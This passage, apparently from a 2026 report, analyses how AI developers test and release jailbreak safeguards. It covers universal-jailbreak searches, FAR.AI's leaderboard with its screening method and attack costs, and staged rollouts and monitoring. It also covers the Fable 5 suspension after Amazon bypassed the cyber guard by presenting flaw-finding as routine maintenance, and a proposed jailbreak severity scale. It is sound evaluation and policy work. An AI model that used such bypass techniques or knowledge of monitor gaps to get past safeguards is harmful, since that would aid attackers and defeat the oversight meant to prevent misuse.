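Contractors mostly tested the Opus 4.8 stand-in. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task without success. ALICE, another testing company, found that the guard was inconsistent on borderline requests but couldn't get the model to finish any of the tasks. Trajectory Labs exploited a flaw in Firefox. It had developed its method on an earlier version of the safeguards, then spent five days adapting it to the launch version.

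The guard therefore lasted "several days" if a breach means completing long attacks reliably, but only hours if it means getting forbidden answers to single questions. The stricter definition is more relevant to a cyberattack carried out by an agent, although individual answers could still help a skilled attacker.

### OpenAI's tests and the UK institute's findings

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. It then checked whether each jailbreak left the model capable enough to be dangerous. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks under the best jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak, so an attacker who got that jailbreak past the guard would have lost almost no capability.

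Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the safeguards for more than a month. OpenAI gave them a copy of the product that showed the monitor's reasoning and the classifier's labels, which ordinary attackers can't see. An attack that produced forbidden answers to several examples passed an initial screening, and OpenAI then tried it on longer tasks because it most wanted to block attacks that work on agents. OpenAI says it addressed all these findings before launch.

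The UK institute had similar access, along with the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long agent tasks, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, then released the model, even though the institute expected to find more.

GPT-5.6 would have failed a release criterion that required a government team to find no universal jailbreak. OpenAI instead used the tests to find and repair weaknesses, which improves a guard but doesn't establish when it is good enough. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the institute had information attackers lack, so an outsider would need more hours than the institute did, but nobody measured how many more.

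The AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they have examined. But for some kinds of request, it reports, jailbreaking one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking the other. If every guard eventually fails, the effort needed to break it is a more useful measure than whether someone succeeded.

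For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran new rounds of automated attacks and retested jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods, since retraining can undo an old repair. Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's own refusals, at least one of eight tries would succeed about half the time, which is why the model still needs guards around it.

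### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

The tests described so far used different tasks and attackers, so their results can't be used to rank developers. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, ran the same attacks on models from four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

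The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. Because these can be combined in more than 100 million ways, the team tested a sample of 1,500 variants. A program chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

The test set had 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every variant on every request would have taken 540,000 tests per model, so the team screened the variants in three stages:

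1. Each variant faced eight requests per domain and had to succeed on at least four of them to continue in that domain.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in the domain and had to succeed on at least 12.
3. Those that remained faced all 72 requests. A variant that succeeded on at least 75%, or 54 requests, counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

The early stages rarely discard a good variant. One that succeeds on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage, if its successes are independent.

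| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert variants | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The table counts each variant once if it was universal in at least one domain. For the two weaker models, the expert's variants worked best in the same domains as the random ones. A developer could therefore use a cheap random search to find a model's weakest domains before paying experts to attack them.

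### What the cost estimate means

The simplest estimate divides what FAR.AI spent by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The team also modelled an attacker who needs only one and wants to save money. This attacker tries each variant on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on 103, and stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is roughly

*c* × [8 + *s*(103 − 8)] × *N* × *d*

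where *c* is the price of one request, *s* is the share of variants that pass the quick screen, and *N* is the average number of variants tried before one succeeds. The factor *d* raises the cost if the successful variants are near-copies of each other, since ten versions of one idea give an attacker fewer ways in than ten different ideas.

With invented values of 2 cents per request, a 10% pass rate, 50 variants and a duplication factor of 2, the cost is $0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $35.

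The figures vary considerably with the method used. FAR.AI's post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24 for a universal cyber jailbreak on Grok 4.5, while the thrifty-attacker model gives $206. The four AI models rank in the same order under both methods, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices.

When no variant succeeds, *N* cannot be estimated directly, so FAR.AI uses the rule of three to set a lower bound. If none of 1,000 random variants works, the true share of working variants could still be as high as about three in 1,000, so an attacker would need to try at least 333 on average. FAR.AI converts such bounds into dollars and reports that a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would probably cost more than $14,000 to find, if one exists.

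That applies only to someone who searches FAR.AI's collection at random, which an expert wouldn't do. If three in 1,000 of the more than 100 million combinations worked, there would still be over 300,000 working attacks. The dollar figure is also rough, because FAR.AI reports the same bound of $14,200 whether or not the attacker screens variants first, even though screening made the search several times cheaper wherever the team found jailbreaks.

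### The grader's misses and the attacks left out

A language model graded each answer in FAR.AI's study on how fully it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. To check the grader, the team labelled 600 answers by hand and rechecked every disagreement. The grader counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones.

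The grader's misses make the 75% cut-off stricter than it looks. If they were spread evenly, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, the grader missed a third of the real successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% on average and pass the final stage only about one time in 12.

The errors probably aren't spread that evenly. FAR.AI counted ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3, which suggests that the grader misses fewer of the clear successes a strong attack produces. The study found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four current models, but that is still less reassuring than the same result would be in cyber, where the grader missed only 11.4%.

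Timm and colleagues argue that the misses don't affect the comparison between models. They are right about the gap between Grok and the two strongest models, which is too large for grading errors to explain. But the hand-labelled sample included 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after review none of them was a real jailbreak. The measured miss rate therefore comes entirely from Gemini and Grok, and the rate for well-defended models is unknown.

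FAR.AI also excluded adaptive attacks, which use the target's responses to improve the next attempt, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. It did not test AI agents either. These omissions matter most for the strongest models. For example, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's adaptive attacker got that model to finish 57% of the simple cyber tasks. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in the week after its release, although the UK institute had found some in every round of testing before the release.

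### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published its attack collection and testing method as part of a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires a model's safeguards to prevent any known or easily discovered jailbreak of the listed kinds from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI set the standard at a level developers can reach with publicly described defences that several of them already use.

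This test works well for rejecting a guard. If an amateur can reliably jailbreak a model for $58, its developer can't plausibly say the guard is ready, whatever the guard's miss rate on other cases. Passing the test is not enough to approve a guard, and FAR.AI says a model that passes may still be insecure.

Developers can also train against a fixed public standard, so a guard could learn to block the listed attacks without becoming stronger in general. FAR.AI withholds some details of the successful attacks from the public and plans to update the standard. But because it shares the full report with developers so they can fix the problems, later versions of the standard need new attacks to remain informative.

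### When nobody finds a universal jailbreak

Developers often report that testers found no universal jailbreak, but they use different definitions.

| Test | Effort | What counted as universal | Found |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 2024 bounty on the prototype | About 4,720 hours | All ten questions, in at least half the detail | 0 |
| February 2025 demo | About 3,700 hours | All eight questions, without substantial changes for each | 1 |
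| Constitutional Classifiers++, final system | 1,736 hours | All eight questions, in at least half the detail | 0 |
| Fable 5's public bounty, on Opus 4.8 | About 1,000 hours | Most or all cyber tasks | 0 |
| FAR.AI on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,500 variants per model | 75% of the requests in one domain | 0 |

A failed search gives a limit on how easy universal jailbreaks are to find. If testers find them at a constant average rate, the rule of three applies to hours as well as to cases. If testers find none in 1,000 hours, we can be 95% confident that similar testers would need at least 333 hours on average to find one.

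That result is useful, but after public release, attackers can quickly spend far more hours on the guard. If 1,000 people each spend ten hours attacking it, and a universal jailbreak takes 333 hours to find on average, they would find about 30 such jailbreaks. Once someone posts one online, everyone else can use it without searching for one themselves.

Total hours are also a poor measure of effort unless a hundred people working ten hours each are as dangerous as ten people working a hundred hours each. Participants in the February 2025 demo averaged about 11 hours, and nobody got through every question until the sixth day. The total for a test can reach thousands of hours even if few people stayed long enough to succeed.

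### Making the result a release criterion

A developer who uses a failed search as a release criterion has to decide in advance how much effort is enough. The invented example in the second section required a guard to add about 5.1 hours per request, or about 204 hours for an attacker who needs 40 answers. A universal jailbreak that takes 204 hours to find and then works every time imposes the same total delay.

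To show with 95% confidence that the average search takes at least that long, the developer would need about 610 hours of testing without a discovery, or about 970 hours if it allows one. Both figures assume that attackers have to find their own jailbreak, so the developer also needs a way to detect and block public ones quickly.

The criterion should set a minimum number of hours for each tester as well as for the whole group. Testers should be able to do what a real attacker can, including automating their attempts and starting again after a block, which participants in Fable's bounty couldn't do. If testers get extra information about the guard, the developer should report results with and without that information, so readers can tell how much it helped.

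The stopping rule matters because developers repair guards during testing. Suppose universal jailbreaks take 100 hours to find on average, and each repair blocks one without making the next any harder to find. A 50-hour test will still find none, and the guard will pass, about 61% of the time. A developer that repairs the guard and repeats the test until it passes has an 85% chance of passing within two tests.

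A fair rule would set the number of hours of attack testing in advance and restart the count each time a successful attack leads to a repair. It would also prevent the release date from ending the test early. The UK institute was still making progress against Fable's safeguards when the model came out, so its findings couldn't show how long the guard would last.

Finally, testers should spend their hours attacking the version that customers will use. In May 2025, Anthropic ran a bounty on unreleased classifiers protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with prizes of up to $25,000 (Anthropic, 2025). On May 22, it announced that this bounty had ended and moved participants to the new Claude Opus 4 system. Testing on an older model gives a developer time to fix problems, but it can miss weaknesses in the final combination of model and guard.

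Tests on earlier versions are still useful when the differences between versions are small. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt its attack to Fable's launch safeguards, so the changes had made the attack harder, but the adapted attack still worked. A developer can do most of its testing on earlier versions if it then freezes the release version, retries every jailbreak that worked before, and gives expert attackers the full number of hours on the frozen version.

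## Releasing in stages

Developers can't learn from attack tests how a guard will behave among millions of real users. They therefore often use a staged rollout, widening access to a model or relaxing its guards in steps, with a check between steps. Each step needs a condition for moving on and a result that would halt or reverse it.

### What each stage can reveal

The least risky first step is to run the guard on live traffic without letting it block anything, as in Anthropic's shadow deployment of December 2025, so that its mistakes don't affect anyone. Live traffic shows how often the guard would fire and on whose work, whereas a laboratory test contains only the harmless requests that testers thought of. If the flags cluster in one profession, or reviewers find that too few are correct, the developer should retrain the guard before it blocks anyone. Because nobody is blocked, this stage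 can't show how users or attackers react to a block.

The guard can then block for a small random share of users while everyone else keeps the old settings. Comparing the two groups shows whether blocking stops the answer from reaching users, and whether people rephrase, switch models or give up. The developer should return to the silent run if blocked text still reaches users, or if many more legitimate tasks fail than expected. This stage is suitable only if the model is already safe enough under the old settings, because they will still apply to most users, including most attackers.

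Vetted partners can spend weeks on real projects, which paid testers rarely do. Their work shows what the model can do on real systems and, if the guard is on, which professional tasks the guard interferes with. A developer should stop adding partners if one of them lets outsiders get access, or if the model proves more dangerous than the tests suggested.

Attackers arrive in large numbers only with general release. Strict settings at that point limit the damage while the developer learns how the attackers work. If someone finds a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's dangerous ability intact, and the developer can't block it quickly, the developer should withdraw the model or send all requests on the affected subject to a fallback.

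Relaxing the guard later amounts to releasing a new one, so the developer should repeat the earlier checks. If the developer relaxes the guard for one subject at a time, it can trace a problem to its cause. It should also keep the old version ready and restore it if the new one allows harmful requests that the old one blocked.

### Anthropic's path to general release

In April 2026 Anthropic planned to test its strongest model and its new cyber safeguards with different groups of users. Under the plan, published on April 7 in *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Anthropic decided against general release because the model was much more capable than earlier ones. Before releasing similar models widely, it wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most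 dangerous outputs, and it would try those first on a less risky Opus model.

That model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out the following week with a guard that blocked prohibited and high-risk cyber requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, lessons from its real-world use would help the company work towards a broad release of Mythos-class models. Trying out a guard on a weaker model first is sensible because an attacker who gets past it reaches only that model, but this also gives skilled attackers less reason to try.

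The partners were testing the model more than the guard. They had used it to find over 10,000 serious flaws by June 2, when Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Those findings showed how much harm could result if a guard missed something, but not how often a guard would miss, because the partners needed the abilities that a public guard would have to block.

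In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that general release required highly robust safeguards, which it and every other developer it knew of had "yet to develop". It released Fable 5 to everyone one week later. Anthropic can't have built the guard in that week, since its bug bounty had already received about 100,000 attempts by June 5. It probably regarded the work as unfinished on June 2 and finished on June 9. But its published condition was that safeguards should reliably prevent misuse, and Anthropic didn't say how it would measure this, so outsiders couldn't tell what had changed.

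Anthropic launched Fable 5 with strict settings, including fallback to Opus 4.8 and a larger safety margin than it had used for earlier models. It then mostly widened access, apart from a suspension in June that ended on July 1, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

After the biology update in August, Anthropic put Mythos 5 inside security tools. It reasoned in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. A customer who runs a scan in Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for finding flaws in code, can't prompt Mythos 5 during the scan and receives only a list of flaws with suggested fixes. This list could also help an attacker, so this approach relies on customers scanning only code they own.

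Anthropic relaxed the cyber rules with Fable 5.1 on September 1 and expected about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in its coding tool, according to *Made with Fable 5.1*. Requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and for writing exploits still went to an Opus model.

In the same release, Anthropic also staged a new restriction on how developers can edit earlier parts of a conversation, which was meant to make distillation harder. The restriction applied at first only to new developer accounts, and existing accounts would get it with later models. New accounts aren't a random sample, so this rollout is a poor way to measure side effects, but it reaches many of the likely offenders early because distillers often use thousands of fake accounts.

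### Vetted access

Some people need the abilities that a public guard blocks. In April, Anthropic began offering security professionals reduced blocking on its weaker models. Its *Cyber Verification Program* describes the October 6 expansion of this offer into three tiers that include Mythos models.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
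| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each | None |

Vetting helps because it lowers the chance that a request is harmful. In the earlier example, a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, so the blocking threshold is 0.1%. If one in 50 exploit-writing requests from the public is malicious (2%), but only one in 5,000 from vetted testers (0.02%), the guard should block the public's requests and allow the testers', even if the wording is identical.

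Vetting makes approved users' credentials worth stealing, because they get a thief past the strictest blocking. Anthropic requires every organisation in the programme to use multi-factor authentication and to replace its access keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key should soon stop working. Red Team applicants also need organisation-controlled devices and background checks on staff. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier with the US government. It can narrow or withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Prohibited uses in all tiers include extortion and the mass destruction of data.

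The rules also exclude some legitimate users. Independent researchers can join only the Defense tier, however skilled they are. Red Team reviews have also been taking more than two weeks because of high demand.

Biologists have waited longer for access. In August Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research and promised access for vetted users. By September it had enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Participants use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, and the model's other safeguards stay in place.

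### Why monitoring needs stored data

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for Mythos-class models began with Fable 5 and affected business customers who had arranged for the company to store nothing. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives examples of attacks that the rule is meant to expose, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, or an espionage campaign spread over many requests. If the company discards each exchange after scoring it, nobody can link the requests that make up such an attack.

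A developer can also search stored data for earlier uses of a newly discovered jailbreak. But 30 days of records can't cover a whole 12-week weapons project, so Anthropic has to flag part of the project before it deletes the records. It can keep flagged data for longer.

By default, Anthropic's employees can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system flags it, and they can't alter the log that records their access.

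Many customers in regulated industries still found the rule hard to accept. Anthropic consulted more than 100 companies and designed an alternative, which it announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's automated systems look for signs of misuse over time. The flags go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them, so the customer has to provide staff to deal with them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A bank's own security team may be better able than Anthropic to recognise a stolen password. But unless the customer reports a new attack, Anthropic could miss the chance to repair the guard for everyone.

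Before this replacement was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no stored data, although it had just explained that stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Exempt organisations that join the Cyber Verification Program can also use its models for internal work without storage. Some approved users may therefore have both weaker blocking and no stored record. Vetting reduces the risk, but it would have been safer to have the new monitoring working before relaxing the storage rule.

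### OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The preview began on June 26 with a small group of trusted partners whose participation OpenAI had disclosed to the government. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* reports that Bloomberg put the number of partners at 20.

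OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it wanted to use the preview to test the safeguards as well as the model, including whether they constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still work efficiently. In higher-risk cases, a classifier could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation, so partners could report on delays as well as refusals. Feedback from twenty trusted partners could reveal a good deal about whether normal work was still possible, but very little about misuse.

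OpenAI said it planned to release the models generally "in the coming weeks", but its announcement didn't specify any result that the guards had to achieve first. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had lifted its restrictions. A White House official disputed that the administration had given any approval, saying that companies don't need permission, and cited a June 2 executive order that bars mandatory federal licensing of AI models. Even so, the government's agreement seems to have opened the next stage.

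General release followed on July 9, after 13 days. In the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI had promised to keep testing during the preview and then publish an updated card. The July card added a summary point about taking "a more conservative approach". OpenAI said its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for previous models. It also let ChatGPT and Codex users easily retry a prompt on a less capable model.

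Better recall alone can explain the tenfold increase only if the earlier guards caught at most a tenth of harmful activity. Otherwise, the new guard must also block many requests that OpenAI used to allow. OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter blocking could inconvenience harmless users and said it would reduce this over time.

OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra by task. The general version helps with secure code review and patching but refuses more advanced work, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, a small group of testers would get stronger cyber access first, and OpenAI would then expand it through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. In August, before the release, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it was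 preparing to deploy while it improved security and monitoring.

### The gates compared

The table shows what each company restricted at each stage and what it needed before moving on.

| Stage | What the company restricted | Condition for the next stage | Published beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 7 | The whole model, to about 50 partners | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs | Yes, but without a measure |
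| Claude Opus 4.7, April | High-risk cyber requests | Lessons from using the guard on live traffic | Only as a general aim |
| Claude Fable 5, June 9 | Most cyber, biology and chemistry requests | Classifiers that raise fewer false alarms | Only as a general aim |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 1 | Exploits, penetration testing and professional biology | Approval for vetted access | Yes for cyber, with detailed entry rules from October |
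| GPT-5.6 preview, June 26 | The whole model family, to about 20 partners | Apparently the government's agreement | No, only a rough date |
| GPT-5.6 general release, July 9 | Far more cyber activity than for earlier models | Lessons from real-world use | Only as a general aim |
| GPT-6 Astra | Advanced cyber work | Expansion from testers to Daybreak | The order of expansion |

The most precise conditions concern who may use a model with fewer blocks. Anthropic tells penetration-testing firms which certificates to send, but it did not say publicly what miss rate, or how many hours of failed attacks, would justify releasing Fable 5. These access rules are easier to write because an applicant either has a certificate or doesn't, but meeting them doesn't show whether the guard works.

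### How much a quiet stage proves

Serious misuse is so rare that a small stage will probably contain none. Suppose 20 people a year would make a serious attempt if everyone had access. A two-week trial with a random 1% of users would contain about 0.008 attempts on average, so more than 99% of the time it would contain none. Even two weeks of general release would contain none almost half the time. A stage limited to partners is even less informative, because developers choose partners for being trustworthy.

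False alarms, by contrast, appear immediately. If the same trial handles a million requests and the guard wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, the developer sees about 500 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10% if they are independent.

The evidence from each stage is biased because blocked customers complain but successful attackers don't report what they got through. A developer that simply responds to this evidence will keep loosening the guard, even if the guard is missing more attacks than before.

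Commercial pressure pushes the same way. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

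Some of this pressure is reasonable, because defenders without a strong model will leave flaws unfixed. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards, so waiting has a downside too. But that argument would justify moving on from any stage, whatever the guard's results. A condition fixed in advance gives the developer a reason to wait despite pressure from customers and competitors.

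The main argument for releasing in stages is that live traffic is the only fully realistic test. OpenAI makes this argument for GPT-5.6, saying that no evaluation can represent every product configuration, multi-step attack or real-world workflow. The argument is convincing for false alarms and installation faults, which developers can find quickly in live use. It is weaker for misses, because live traffic provides no evidence of them until someone attacks and the developer notices.

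Developers can partly solve this by planting attacks. Red-teamers would use ordinary accounts during each stage, and the reviewers wouldn't know which accounts were theirs. The developer could count how many of these attacks the guard and the reviewers caught, so a stage could fail even if no real attacker had tested it. If they caught all of 60 independent attacks, the rule of three would put the miss rate for attacks of that kind below 5%. OpenAI said its outside red-teamers would keep working during the GPT-5.6 preview, which comes close to this, although they had only 13 days.

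## Finding and repairing failures after release

Claude Fable 5's first general release lasted three days, from June 9 to June 12, 2026. Anthropic switched the model off after the US government learned that researchers had found a way past its cyber guard.

Developers should expect such discoveries. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that in the same month Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can hold against every adversarial prompt. A developer therefore needs to decide before release how it will hear about failures, how fast it must repair them, and what would make it withdraw the model.

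### How Fable 5 went offline

On the evening of June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called again at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without giving details of the threat.

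The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which the government had never before used to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the think tank Center for a New American Security. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the US and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

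Amazon's technique was to present the search for flaws as routine software maintenance. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same answers to learn where a program is weak. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘Fix this code’* that Moussouris concluded nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass and any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders.

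On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted organisations but kept the restrictions on Fable. Wingrove and Metz (2026) say in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says this classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

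### The government's case and Anthropic's

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's account. He said a trusted partner had found a way to bypass the guardrails that separate the public model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Sacks considered a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

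The administration had some grounds for alarm. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, and Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5. Officials couldn't tell within a day whether a simple bypass was an isolated gap or a sign of a much larger one, and the model was already public. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the administration would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

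Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. When Anthropic later tested this, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, partly for the same reason.

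These tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were not especially dangerous. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because they used known and fairly simple flaws, and so can't show whether it would also expose flaws that only Fable can find. To find out, testers would need to try the technique on software with difficult, unpublished flaws and compare the results with those of Mythos 5, which lacks Fable's guard.

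When the new classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the new classifier did little to keep attackers from learning about these flaws, and its main benefit was to get Fable back online.

### Which release criterion had failed

Before launch, Anthropic said it expected the cyber guard to withstand several days of continuous attack by experts. Amazon had its report ready two days after the public release, but Anthropic hadn't defined what counted as a breach, so nobody could say whether the guard had fallen short of that expectation. Amazon's technique wasn't a universal jailbreak, so the guard hadn't failed the test that Anthropic stressed most.

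In early July, Anthropic published a list of what the guard should block. Under that list, finding flaws that other models can already find is "low-risk dual use", which the guard often allows, while developing exploits is "high-risk dual use", which it should block. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the system had worked as intended. That seems right for most of the answers, but the demonstration code looks like something the guard should have blocked under Anthropic's policy, even if a much weaker model could have written it.

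The government in effect applied a stricter criterion, requiring a developer to fix or withdraw a cyber-capable model as soon as a credible partner demonstrates a bypass. Anthropic objected that this would halt nearly all new releases, because every guard in the industry has narrow weaknesses. The objection is fair against a permanent recall, but less so against a pause of a day or two while someone checks how far a bypass extends.

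Anthropic and the government had no agreed condition for withdrawing a model. Such a condition would specify how serious a bypass has to be, who confirms it, and how many hours the developer then has to withdraw the model. Without one, they had to argue about severity during the emergency.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's July post also included a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which the company is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get an initial level.

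| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The answers match a domain expert's work or greatly speed it up | Existing tools or weaker models give the same help |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | It is already public, or very easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

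Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. If anyone can run a jailbreak but only an expert can tell which of its answers are useful, its capability gain is lower.

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor records CJS-0 without scoring the other axes. This rule keeps developers from treating a well-known, easy jailbreak as an emergency when it reveals only textbook information. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the draft's examples. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a basic database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

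An assessor may raise the initial level but not lower it. The draft suggests raising it when a single answer is dangerous enough on its own, when the jailbreak can't be repaired soon, or when it becomes much worse in combination with other known weaknesses. Developers often grade jailbreaks of their own models, and a serious one embarrasses them, so it makes sense to prevent them from arguing a high total down afterwards.

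But a developer can still give a technique low scores on the axes, and a zero for capability gain makes the overall level zero whatever the other scores are. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would be CJS-0 because weaker models could do the same. Anyone who gave it even a small capability gain would then have to count how simple it was to find and use, which could raise its level considerably. With the scale, the two sides would have known exactly what they disagreed about, but they would still have needed someone to settle it.

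### The same jailbreak at two dates

The draft illustrates the zero-gain rule with Log4Shell, a critical flaw made public in December 2021 in a logging component used by a huge amount of software. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been high.

If the technique worked only on this flaw and its finder kept it secret, it would score zero for breadth and discoverability, and the total might be modest. The assessor could still raise the level, because a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software is dangerous even if the technique is narrow.

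If someone used the same technique on the same model today and got the same answer, the capability gain would be zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The assessor would stop there and record CJS-0, even if the technique were now public and worked on the first try.

A jailbreak's severity level is only valid for a particular date because it is measured against the tools and models available at the time, so a developer should record which ones it used as the baseline. The baseline also depends on how well other companies guard their models. If a rival releases an equally capable model with a weak guard, jailbreaking a well-guarded model adds less capability. The lower score accurately reflects the added risk, but a developer could use it to justify neglecting its own guard.

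### Rival scales and objections

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). Anthropic's competitors may find it easier to adopt a proposal from the Forum than one from Anthropic.

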